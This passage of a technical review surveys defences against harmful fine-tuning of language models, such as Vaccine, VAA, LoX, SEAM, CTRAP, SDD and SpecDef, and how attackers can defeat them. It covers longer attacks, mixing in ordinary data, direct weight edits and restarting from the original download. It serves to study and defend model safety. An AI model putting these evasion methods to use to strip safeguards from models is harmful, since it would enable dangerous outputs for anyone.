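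2. The gradients give the worst change for each layer, $\epsilon_l = \rho\,\nabla_{e_l}L_s / \lVert\nabla L_s\rVert$. The length in the denominator covers all the layers together, so they share one budget of size $\rho$.
3. The defender runs the same batch again, adding $\epsilon_l$ to the output of each layer, and computes the gradient with respect to the weights.
4. The defender updates the weights with this second gradient and discards the changes to the activations.

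If a model had two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, the combined length would be 5, and a budget of $\rho = 2$ would give the layers changes of length 1.2 and 1.6. The second pass doubles the training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step on Llama-2-7B, but uses hardly any more memory.

Huang and colleagues chose activations because of a pattern they call harmful embedding drift. They found that fine-tuning moved a model's activations on its refusal examples further when the customer's data contained more harmful examples. They conjecture that this drift breaks the refusals. However, a model can hardly change its answers without changing its activations, so drift would probably appear whatever caused the damage.

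In the main test of Vaccine, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA for about 4,000 steps on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify. They then measured the harmful score, the percentage of answers to new dangerous prompts that a classifier judged unsafe. Vaccine lowered this score from 52.6% to 42.8% when 5% of the data was harmful, from 55.2% to 48.2% with 10%, and only from 60.0% to 56.6% with 20%.

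These scores are high partly because the models were not very safe to begin with. Huang and colleagues report a harmful score of 43.8% for the Vaccine model before any customer fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with 5% harmful data therefore left the Vaccine model about as safe as it was before.

Raising the radius $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score after fine-tuning from 54.4% to 44.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on the film reviews from 94.4% to 89.0%. Searching for the worst direction seems worthwhile, because random noise lowered the harmful score to 37.2% only at a strength that cut accuracy to 56.4%.

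### Choosing which layers to disturb

In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that Vaccine works better when it perturbs only some of the model's layers. Perturbing about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6%, compared with 23.8% for perturbing all of them. The last ten layers also had much smaller gradients on harmful examples, which suggested choosing layers by gradient size instead of trying every combination.

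Their method, T-Vaccine, periodically measures the gradient at each layer on a batch of harmful examples. At each training step, the defender draws eight layers at random, choosing each with probability proportional to the length of its gradient, then applies Vaccine to them and freezes the rest. This lowers memory use from 34 to 23 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. Unlike Vaccine, T-Vaccine needs some harmful answers, and Liu and colleagues used 200.

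They also had a fine-tuning service in mind. Their main test again used Llama-2-7B and 1,000 examples, this time for about 2,000 steps. The table gives the harmful scores.

| Share of harmful data | Ordinary refusal training | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 30.9% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 45.7% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 79.2% | 59.9% | 48.3% |

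The refusals were much better at the start than in the original Vaccine experiments, so this is a clearer test. T-Vaccine roughly doubled the share of harmful data needed to do the same damage. Its score with 20% harmful data was about the same as the score of ordinary refusal training with 10%. That could help a company whose customers upload a few bad examples, but it would be less effective against someone who trains on harmful data alone.

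The results also depend on the model. Qwen2-7B with ordinary refusal training had a harmful score of only 2.6% after the same attack with 10% harmful data, so any defence had little to improve.

### Protecting the refusals that break first

Vaccine gives every refusal example the same importance. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning damages some refusals much sooner than others, and often the same ones regardless of the customer's task or the share of harmful data. The safety loss on the examples damaged sooner was also more sensitive to changes in the model's weights.

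Their method, VAA, begins with a trial run. The defender fine-tunes an already safe model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful data and notes which refusals turn into harmful answers at any point. These form the vulnerable group, and the remaining refusals form the other. The defender then trains the model that will be released, using the following loss for group $i$:

$$(1 - \lambda)\,L_i(\theta) + \lambda\,L_i(\theta + \epsilon_i)$$

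Here $\epsilon_i$ is the worst small change to the weights for that group. The value of $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns to refuse and then to refuse even when its weights are disturbed. A sampler chooses the group for each batch and shifts towards whichever currently has the higher loss. The aim is to lower the loss of the worse group, which an average over all examples could hide.

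Chen and colleagues also assumed a fine-tuning service, but their attack trained all the model's weights. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight Llama model for about 625 steps on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. When the rest were film reviews, the harmful score was 20.0% with VAA, 27.7% with Vaccine and 32.9% with ordinary refusal training. VAA also reduced the accidental damage from fine-tuning on film reviews alone, with a score of 12.4% instead of 23.1%.

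Most of the improvement seems to come from the grouping. Without it, the score was 26.4%, close to Vaccine's. Training only on the vulnerable group gave a worse score, 29.3%, so the model also needs the examples that are harder to break. The groups found with a Llama model also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, where VAA lowered the score from 33.1% to 22.1%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that VAA reduces the breakdown of refusals but doesn't entirely prevent it.

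### Sharpness-aware unlearning

The min-max loss can also protect unlearning. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) replaced the safety loss with a forget loss, which is low when the model predicts the dangerous texts badly. The inner step finds the small weight change that would best restore the dangerous knowledge, and the outer step trains the model to keep that knowledge suppressed despite the change. Their attacker fine-tunes the model directly rather than through a service provider.

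They tested the method on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, together with an unlearning method that treats the dangerous texts as answers to avoid. Before the attack, the model answered 26% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, with or without SAM. The attacker then fine-tuned it for one epoch on a few texts from the forget set, all of them harmful.

| Texts used in the attack | Accuracy without SAM | Accuracy with SAM |
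|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43% | 30% |
| 40 | 61% | 50% |
| 60 | 63% | 55% |

SAM gave substantial protection against training on 20 texts, but training on 60 texts restored most of the lost accuracy even with SAM. Repeating the same texts restored less accuracy than adding new ones. After three epochs on 20 texts, accuracy was 41% with SAM and 63% without it.

Fan and colleagues also tried other ways of smoothing the forget loss, including averaging it over random weight changes and directly penalising its gradient. All helped, but accuracy with them was between 57% and 60% after the attack with 60 texts.

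*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for the quick recovery. Unlearning, with or without SAM, separates dangerous from ordinary texts mainly along the dominant directions in the model's features, and relearning easily reverses those changes. Changes along minor directions largely survive the attack. The paper's method therefore also separates the texts along minor directions, which left accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions markedly lower after relearning.

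### LoX: extending the change without training

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, try to reach a more stable region by arithmetic alone. The defender needs the model from before safety training as well as the safe one. Subtracting their weights gives $\Delta W$, the change that safety training made to each weight matrix. A standard method, singular value decomposition, then splits this change into directions ordered by size. LoX adds more of the change along the $k$ largest:

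$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,U_k U_k^\top \Delta W$$

The columns of $U_k$ are those largest directions. The main experiment used $\alpha = 1.25$ and $k = 6$, the smallest number of directions that could reproduce the safe model's refusals on their own. If safety training moved a matrix by 3 along one of the six directions and by 1 along a minor one, LoX would increase the 3 to 6.75 and leave the 1 unchanged.

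LoX is intended for both open-weight models and fine-tuning services. Perin and colleagues safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves, then attacked it by fine-tuning it solely on 100 harmful examples for about 100 steps. LoX lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 63% to 9%. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, the share was 7% with LoX and 52% without it.

LoX gave less consistent results against an attack that uses only ten examples to train the model to see itself as completely obedient. With LoX, the attack succeeded on 12%, 38% and 77% of requests in three runs, compared with an average of 84% without it. On a version of Llama-2-7B trained on about a third as much safety data, LoX raised the attack's average success rate from 69% to 81%.

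Extending the change also damages the model. Before any attack, its helpfulness rating fell from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5, and at $\alpha = 1.5$ some of its answers to harmful requests became incoherent.

Perin and colleagues explain the protection by plotting how often harmful requests succeed across a plane through weight space. Safety training had left the model in a narrow valley, close to unsafe regions. LoX moved it to a wide, flat area, where the same fine-tuning no longer pushed it into an unsafe region. The plot also fits a simpler explanation, that LoX makes the attack start further from the unsafe regions.

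### When fine-tuning leaves the region

If the min-max training worked perfectly, every model within a distance $\rho$ of the released one would still be safe. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) defines a related distance for unlearning, the relearn margin, as the smallest weight change that lets an attack succeed. A robust-basin loss tries to make this kind of margin larger than $\rho$, but it relies on the questionable assumption that fine-tuning will stay within the margin.

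A rough calculation shows how small the region can be. Fan and colleagues used $\rho = 0.01$. Suppose an attacker trains all seven billion weights and each moves by a learning rate of 0.00001 in the first step. The length of that step is

$$10^{-5} \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 0.84$$

or more than 80 times the radius. Much of this movement may have little effect on the forgotten knowledge, but the min-max argument doesn't cover a model that far away. SAM still helped in the experiments, so the smoothness must extend some way beyond the region used in training. The defender has no guarantee of how far. Simply choosing a much larger radius doesn't solve the problem, because at $\rho = 0.1$ the disturbances already made the unlearning itself less effective.

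Vaccine's radius applies to activations, and nothing limits how far fine-tuning can move them. Even within the radius, the defender has tested only one estimated worst direction, and the estimate is reliable only for small changes. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) restricts the search to the part of weight space most important for safety, but its analysis still assumes a small radius, and an attacker can also change the weights outside that part.

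*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured how well refusals survive weight changes in random directions. A higher score means a wider safe region. On fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Vaccine scored 28.8, a modest improvement over the 21.1 for plain LoRA fine-tuning. The paper's own method, which repairs safety after fine-tuning, scored 56.1. Random directions are an easy test, since an attacker follows the gradient of the harmful loss.

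The premise is more plausible for a hosted service, where the provider sets the learning rate and the number of steps. Huang and colleagues also argue that a provider can more easily detect data with a high share of harmful examples. But in their own results, Vaccine protects less as the customer supplies more data. With 5% of the examples harmful, its harmful score rose from 41.4% with 500 examples to 55.4% with 2,500. With open weights, the attacker can keep training, and Zloczower and colleagues found that harmfulness rose in longer attacks on Vaccine, VAA and sharpness-aware unlearning.

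Fine-tuning can also change the shape of the region. Guo and colleagues estimated how sensitive a model's refusals were to the most damaging small change in each block of weights. Ordinary refusal training had reduced this sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased it 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while the equivalent measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. Using a variant of SAM during the later fine-tuning limited the early damage but helped less as the amount of data grew.

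## Losses that make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model

A robust-basin loss is reliable only while the model stays near its released weights. With a self-destruction loss, an attacker can move the model further from those weights and lower its loss on harmful data, but the method is designed to destroy the model's general ability in the process.

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a defender might want harmful fine-tuning to ruin the model. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned two unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B, one of them unlearned with RepNoise, on 500 harmful examples. Both resisted at first, but after about 400 steps they were roughly as harmful as an undefended model. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the models' general ability, since a model that learns quickly from new examples can relearn the harmful task whatever the defender removed. They therefore want harmful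 fine-tuning to destroy the general ability as well.

Before this idea appeared, Henderson and colleagues used the name "self-destructing" for models trained with MLAC, which blocks one harmful task without making the whole model collapse.

### SEAM: opposing gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, try to link the two losses directly. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the harmful loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions. The central term of their method, SEAM, is the cosine of the angle between them:

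$$\cos(g_h, g_c) = \frac{g_h \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and $-1$ when they are opposite. The defender trains the model to make the cosine as low as possible.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses are $g_h = (2, 0)$ and $g_c = (-3, 4)$. The cosine between them is $-6/(2 \times 5) = -0.6$. If an attacker takes one gradient descent step on the harmful loss with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by $(-0.2, 0)$. The harmful loss falls by about 0.4, and the ordinary loss rises by about $(-3) \times (-0.2) = 0.6$. The same step would leave the ordinary loss almost unchanged if $g_c$ were $(0, 5)$, and would lower it by about 0.6 if $g_c$ were $(3, 4)$.

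The size of the damage also depends on the length of $g_c$, which the cosine doesn't measure. With $g_c = (-0.03, 0.04)$ the cosine is still $-0.6$, but the ordinary loss rises by only 0.006. The ordinary gradient is short in a model that has been trained well on similar data, so a cosine near $-1$ doesn't guarantee much damage from the first few steps.

In outline, the full loss is

$$-\log L_h(\theta) + \alpha\,L_s(\theta) + \beta\cos(g_h, g_c)$$

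The first term raises the harmful loss, much as RepNoise does. The attack then takes more steps, which gives it more chances to damage the model. The second term trains the model to refuse. Unusually, the loss has no separate term for ordinary ability, because Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals preserved it better.

#### Estimating the second derivatives

To lower the cosine, the defender has to know how both gradients change as the weights move, which involves the Hessians $H_h$ and $H_c$ of the two losses. Write $\hat g_h$ and $\hat g_c$ for the gradients scaled to length 1, and $q$ for the cosine. The exact gradient of the cosine term is

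$$\frac{H_h(\hat g_c - q\,\hat g_h)}{\lVert g_h\rVert} + \frac{H_c(\hat g_h - q\,\hat g_c)}{\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

Each Hessian appears only as a product with a single vector $v$, and two ordinary gradients are enough to estimate such a product:

$$H v \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

The defender computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along $v$, computes the gradient again and divides the difference by $\epsilon$. If a slope changes from 2.000 to 2.003 when $\epsilon = 0.001$, the estimate is 3. Booster and TAR drop the second derivatives, whereas SEAM estimates them by computing two extra gradients per training step. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, but a very small $\epsilon$ causes rounding errors. Wang and colleagues used 0.001. Values of 0.000001 and of 0.01 or more either damaged the released model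 or weakened the collapse.

#### Results

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with SEAM for 500 steps, using 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca. Its average score on four general tests fell only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 other harmful examples for 250 steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is a classifier's score out of 100, and ability is the average on the four tests, where guessing scores about 25%.

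| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7% | 2.6 | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6% | 3.1 | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7% | 5.5 | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8% | 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

The undefended model lost almost no ability under the same attacks, so the defence must have caused the collapse. The cosine term seems to be responsible. When Wang and colleagues cut its weight $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.0001, the attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 left the model with a harmfulness of 67.5 and an ability of 47.3%.

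Collapse explains the low harmfulness only in the bottom two rows. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the sample answers were still fluent refusals, so the low harmfulness comes from ordinary resistance. At 0.0001, the model produced strings of words such as "to", "the" and "you".

SEAM also worked on four newer models, but less well. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 and ability exceeds 30%. By that standard, one attack succeeded on the Llama-3 model with three billion weights (harmfulness 17.5, ability 40.4%) and one on the model with eight billion (12.6 and 35.5%). Both harmfulness scores were far below the roughly 78 that the same attacks produced in the undefended versions. SEAM itself lowered the larger model's ability from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack.

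### CTRAP: a trap one step away

CTRAP uses the same kind of look-ahead as Booster but wants a different result. The defender simulates one harmful step and trains the resulting model to print the word "error" whatever the conversation is about:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{collapse}}(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \rho\,\nabla L_h(\theta)$$

The collapse loss is the average of $-\log p(e \mid \text{text so far})$ over ordinary dialogue, where $e$ is the error token. It is low when the model predicts $e$ at every position. By contrast, *Antibody* trains the model at $\theta'$ to refuse.

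The defender trains the released model to respond normally to much the same dialogue. The model therefore has to work at $\theta$ and break at $\theta'$, a short distance away along the harmful gradient. A robust-basin loss is meant to keep the loss landscape flat around the released model, while CTRAP is meant to make the model's performance drop sharply in the harmful direction.

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for fine-tuning services. They trained three models with it, then fine-tuned them with LoRA for 20 epochs on 100 to 500 harmful examples. The table shows how often a classifier judged the models' answers to new dangerous prompts to be harmful.

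| Model | Ordinary safety training, 300 examples | CTRAP, 300 examples | Ordinary safety training, 500 examples | CTRAP, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.8% | 2.5% | 65.5% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 21.7% | 2.1% | 36.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 36.4% | 2.7% | 52.6% | 30.7% |

The protection is strong up to 300 fine-tuning examples, but on Llama-2-7B it was failing by 500. The model had probably not fully collapsed by then, since a collapsed model should produce far fewer harmful answers.

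The paper has no test of general ability after an attack. It includes a few sample answers that begin normally and then repeat "error" until they end, so the model did collapse in some cases. The table can't show how often collapse happened, or how many of the other answers were refusals.

CTRAP is also sensitive to the length of the simulated step, $\rho$. With 100 harmful examples, the harmful score was 2.2% at $\rho = 0.1$, but between 8.4% and 12.2% at the four other values tested, which ranged from 0.01 to 1. These tests appear to use Llama-2-7B, which scored 13.0% with ordinary safety training, so the worst step length removed nearly all of CTRAP's benefit.

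### SDD: fluent answers to the wrong question

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to get the same effect with ordinary fine-tuning on unusual data. They pair each harmful prompt with a good answer to an unrelated question. For example, a request for help killing someone might get instructions for making coffee. They built 8,000 such pairs, covering 14 types of harm, and used a second model to reject answers that were too close to the prompt's subject.

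Chen and colleagues reason that harmful fine-tuning makes harmful answers more likely than the model's earlier answers. In a normal safe model, those earlier answers are refusals, so the attack suppresses only refusals. In an SDD model, they are fluent and helpful, so the attack should damage the model's ability to produce such writing at all.

This doesn't follow from the attacker's loss alone. Fine-tuning lowers the probability of the coffee instructions as an answer to a question about killing, but the loss doesn't measure their probability as an answer to a question about coffee. Any wider damage has to come from the weights that the two cases share. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, harmful fine-tuning lowers general accuracy in some settings, but they don't prove that SDD training leads to those settings.

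In the experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat with SDD never gave an answer with the worst possible harm rating, even after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. After the same fine-tuning, the undefended model gave such answers to 80% of requests. On the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, the rate after this attack was 18.1% with SDD and 43.3% without it.

Harmful fine-tuning also reduced the ability of the SDD version of the chat model, which scored 29.3% on MMLU, down from 47.0%, and 13.8% on a test of elementary science questions, down from 33.0%. However, Chen and colleagues don't report how the same attack affected an undefended model's ability, so some of this damage may not be due to SDD. Undefended models lost little ability in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but Hossain and colleagues found that harsh settings alone can ruin an undefended model.

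An SDD model answers dangerous questions with irrelevant text even before an attack, which would puzzle many users. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the answer begins with a refusal. This version protected the model about as well as the original.

### What the argument needs

For deliberate collapse to stop an attacker, four things have to be true:

1. The attacker's data move the weights in roughly the direction that the defender's unsafe examples did.
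2. Moving in that direction keeps damaging the model until it is useless.
3. The attacker can't easily find another route that makes the model harmful and keeps it capable.
4. Honest users' data don't move the weights in the same direction.

There is fairly good evidence that these defences work against harmful data they were not built with. Wang and colleagues built a SEAM defence from seven categories of BeaverTails and attacked it with the other seven. At the lowest learning rate, harmfulness reached 11.7 with ability at 49.7%, which barely counts as a success for the attacker. At every higher rate, harmfulness was at most 1.5, and ability fell to between 47.7% and 26.6%. Adding random noise to the attacker's gradients also made little difference. However, both sets of categories came from the same collection. SDD was tested more strictly in this respect, since the harmful prompts in its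 main attack came from a different collection than those in its defence.

### Whether the link survives

SEAM makes the gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but the attack soon changes those weights. In the two-weight example, the ordinary loss has a slope of $-3$ along the first weight. If its curvature there is 10, moving that weight by $-0.2$ changes the slope to $-5$, and the next harmful step does more damage. If the curvature is $-10$, the slope becomes $-1$ after one step and $+1$ after two equal steps. From then on, harmful training improves the model's ordinary ability. The cosine term can't rule out this second case because it constrains only the gradients' directions at the released weights.

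Wang and colleagues tested this with slower and longer attacks. The table gives the results for SEAM on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Learning rate | Steps | Harmfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2,500 | 6.3 | 45.5% |
| 0.000001 | 12,500 | 9.9 | 39.2% |
| 0.000001 | 50,000 | 0.0 | 25.7% |
| 0.000005 | 2,500 | 9.7 | 40.5% |
| 0.000005 | 12,500 | 0.0 | 25.7% |
| 0.000005 | 50,000 | 0.0 | 25.0% |

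At both learning rates, the link evidently lasted far beyond the 250 steps of the main attack, long enough to destroy the model. This is the best evidence for SEAM. But an attacker can stop at any point, and two of the intermediate models were just below the threshold for success and kept much of their ability. Each learning rate had only three checkpoints, so there could easily be a better stopping point for the attacker between them.

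They also tried an attack that reverses the cosine term to escape the trap. Harmfulness stayed at or below 8.2, and the model still collapsed at higher learning rates. Their explanation is that the path training took to the trap is hard to retrace. Zloczower and colleagues, who did not test SEAM, found that longer attacks made CTRAP and SDD models more harmful.

As further support, Wang and colleagues plot gradients from many batches. The harmful and ordinary gradients point in opposite directions for SEAM but overlap for the undefended model. The plot covers one weight matrix in one layer and leaves out the direction in which the gradients vary most, so it is weak evidence about the angle between the complete gradients.

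### Keeping the model capable with ordinary data

An attacker can try to get around a collapse trap by training on ordinary examples along with the harmful ones. Unless the gradients of the two losses are exactly opposite, a small step in some direction lowers both losses. In the two-weight example, a small step along $(-0.4, -0.8)$ lowers both, even though the cosine between the gradients is $-0.6$. With billions of weights, the gradients can hardly be made exactly opposite on all possible data. Whether an attacker would find a useful direction of this kind has to be tested by experiment.

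In one SEAM experiment, a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful and the rest came from Alpaca. The model's ability after fine-tuning was 50.8%, almost the same as before, so the ordinary data prevented the collapse. But its harmfulness was only 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. The protection came from the model resisting the harmful training, probably helped by the terms that train refusals and raise the loss on harmful data.

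In a second experiment, the attacker trained on harmful data and added a loss on ordinary instructions, with a weight of up to 0.2. The defended model's ability rose only from 42.7% to 44.6%, while its harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4. The undefended model's harmfulness was still 65.7 at a weight of 0.2.

These results are better than the geometry suggests. However, harmfulness rose with the share of harmful data in the first experiment and with the weight on ordinary data in the second, and both experiments stopped just short of the threshold of 10. Wang and colleagues say that future work should test attacks designed to preserve ability. The Alpaca data in both experiments also came from the collection the defender had used to set the trap, and it is unclear whether other ordinary data would help an attacker more or less.

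An attack that uses no gradient steps does not trigger the model's collapse. Wang and colleagues report that one such attack, which edits the weights directly, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests despite SEAM.

An attempt to repair a collapsed model by fine-tuning it for 50 epochs on 10,000 examples never raised its ability above 25.8%. But an attacker who still has the original download doesn't need to repair the ruined copy, and can start again from the original and try gentler settings.

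### Collapse by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data could in principle also trigger the collapse. All three groups tested for this, and none found it. CTRAP models averaged 93.7% on film reviews and 40.7% on school mathematics, compared with 93.0% and 40.7% for models given ordinary safety training. SEAM models learned harmless tasks about as well as undefended models, though they scored slightly lower on school mathematics (17.3% versus 18.8%). The SDD chat model's MMLU score rose from 47.0% to 49.1% after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations.

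Those tasks are far from anything dangerous. Wang and colleagues ran a harder test with 2,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, paired with helpful answers. After three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning on these pairs, the SEAM model's ability score had risen from 50.8% to 52.4%. It wrongly refused 8% of safe prompts, down from 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones.

A few harmful examples in a customer's data didn't ruin a SEAM model either. With 5% harmful data, its ability score was 52.6%, slightly higher than before. Yi and colleagues ran similar tests on CTRAP, with up to 25% harmful data mixed into film reviews, but reported only how harmful the answers were, not whether the model could still classify the reviews. That is a serious omission for a fine-tuning service, because a customer who overlooked some bad examples might get back a model that prints "error".

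None of the three papers tests the effect on honest users who need to train on harmful text, for example to generate material for testing a content filter. Their data would look much like an attacker's, so a trap that works as intended would ruin their models too. With open weights they could download the model again, but they would have to work out that the defence, rather than a mistake in their own training, had caused the failure.

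## Slowing gradient descent, and the proof that this can be reversed

Self-destruction losses are meant to change what harmful fine-tuning produces, but a defender could instead try to make it take too many steps to be worthwhile. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati and colleagues work out what determines the number of steps and which of those factors a defender can change. From this they derive SpecDef, a method that makes fine-tuning fail, and then prove that an informed attacker can undo it. SpecDef changes the weights directly, without a loss, but it isolates an effect that some resistance losses try to achieve by training.

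### Curvature, distance and accuracy

Gradient descent has to take shorter steps when the curvature is higher. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest curvature, so that moving the weights by one unit changes the slope by at most $\Lambda$. A learning rate of $1/\Lambda$ lowers the loss by at least $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2/(2\Lambda)$ per step. Above $2/\Lambda$, training can diverge. For example, the loss $50\,\theta^2$ has a curvature of 100, and each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - 100\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, the factor is 0.9 and $\theta$ shrinks toward the minimum at 0. With 0.03, the factor is $-2$, so the distance to the minimum doubles at every step.

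Two classical results turn this into a number of steps $T$. Let $D$ be the distance from the released weights to a solution. Ordinary gradient descent reaches a point where the slope is at most $\epsilon$ within

$$T = \frac{\Lambda^2 D^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. Nesterov's method, which adds a form of momentum, is faster. If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible loss after

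$$T = D\sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps. A hundredfold increase in curvature multiplies the first number by 10,000 and the second by about ten. Doubling the distance multiplies them by four and about two.

Rosati and colleagues present these as the numbers of steps an attacker needs, but the proofs show only that that many steps are enough. No method that uses only gradients can improve much on Nesterov's rate for the hardest loss with a given curvature, but the harmful loss of a particular model may be far easier to minimize. High curvature therefore removes the attacker's guarantee of fast training, but experiments are needed to show whether training is actually slow.

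### Three ways to slow an attacker

The attacker chooses the accuracy $\epsilon$, so the defender can change the curvature or the distance. A third option is to trap the attacker in a bad local minimum, where the harmful loss is still high but rises in every direction.

Rosati and colleagues reject defenses that trap an attacker's training in a bad minimum, because theoretical work on deep networks suggests that such minima are rare, and finding one can be computationally infeasible. An attacker who gets stuck can also escape by adding noise to the training steps.

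They reject distance because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks, and earlier methods that tried to increase the distance by raising the harmful loss didn't work. This argument is weaker because it relies on the results of past attempts. In the small image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, unlearning was harder to reverse when it had moved the weights further, so distance may help in some settings.

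The remaining option is curvature. If $\Lambda$ is large enough, the attacker has to choose between a learning rate at which training diverges and one so low that the updates have no effect. The lower limit is partly practical, since many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about 0.000001, according to Rosati and colleagues.

### How a weight matrix controls the curvature

The defender can raise the curvature by increasing a weight that sits between two others. In a network with three weights in a row, the output is $f = w_3 w_2 w_1 x$. The slope with respect to $w_1$ is $w_3 w_2 x$, and this slope changes with $w_3$ at the rate $w_2 x$. The curvature between $w_1$ and $w_3$ is therefore proportional to $w_2$, so raising $w_2$ from 1 to 1,000 makes that curvature a thousand times larger.

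The same is true of matrices. A matrix's largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In a deep network, some blocks of the Hessian are products $ABC$ in which $B$ is a weight matrix. Rosati and colleagues prove that

$$\sigma_1(H) \ge \sigma_r(A)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma_s(C)\,\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2$$

where $\sigma_r(A)$ and $\sigma_s(C)$ are singular values of the other two factors, and the angles $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ measure how badly the directions that the three matrices stretch are lined up. If either angle is 90 degrees, the bound is zero and promises nothing. Otherwise the defender can raise the curvature as far as desired by enlarging $\sigma_1(B)$.

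They checked the bound on very small networks, where they could compute the full Hessian. When the chosen matrix had a largest singular value of 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true value averaged 580. These figures are for the curvature of the network's output. The theorem extends to the curvature of the loss if the model is still far from fitting the attacker's data.

### SpecDef

In SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, the defender multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a number $\alpha$. This alone would normally ruin the model, so the defender also inserts a layer next to each matrix that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. In exact arithmetic, the two layers together compute what the original one did.

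Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 0.5, and the defender chooses $\alpha = 1{,}000{,}000$. The layer now multiplies by 500,000 and the inserted layer by 0.000001, so an input of 1 still gives 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.00001, one step of an optimizer such as Adam could raise the inserted weight from 0.000001 to 0.000011, which changes the output from 0.5 to 5.5. In the original model, a step of the same size would have changed the output only to 0.50001.

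The method needs no unsafe examples, and applying it to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, took less than 15 seconds. Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, the Llama model's scores on general tests changed by no more than one percentage point.

### Results on three kinds of model

In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues enlarged the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In one attack, they trained the ordinary model on harmful answers from BeaverTails. In the other, they used WMDP questions to train a version whose biological knowledge had been removed by another method. Each run stopped when the model scored above 60% on the attacker's measure or diverged, which they defined as a doubling of its perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so it doubles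 when the error rises by about 0.69.

The table gives averages over three runs at the lowest learning rate they used, 0.000001.

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Biology accuracy when stopped | Runs that diverged | Harmful answers when stopped | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 61.6% after 120 steps | None | 61.9% after 293 steps | None |
| 1,000 | 42.4% after 176 steps | Some | 67.4% after 33 steps | Some |
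| 10,000 | 20.4% after 13 steps | All | 61.7% after 13 steps | Some |
| 1,000,000 | 21.6% after 10 steps | All | 4.3% after 10 steps | All |

A multiplier of 10,000 was enough to stop the model from relearning biology at all five learning rates. With harmful fine-tuning, every run diverged at every rate only once the multiplier reached a million. The harmfulness scores between these extremes are hard to interpret because the classifier sometimes flagged garbled text as harmful.

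A multiplier that is too small to cause divergence can speed up the attack, as the row for 1,000 shows, because the enlarged weights also produce larger gradients. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend only high multipliers.

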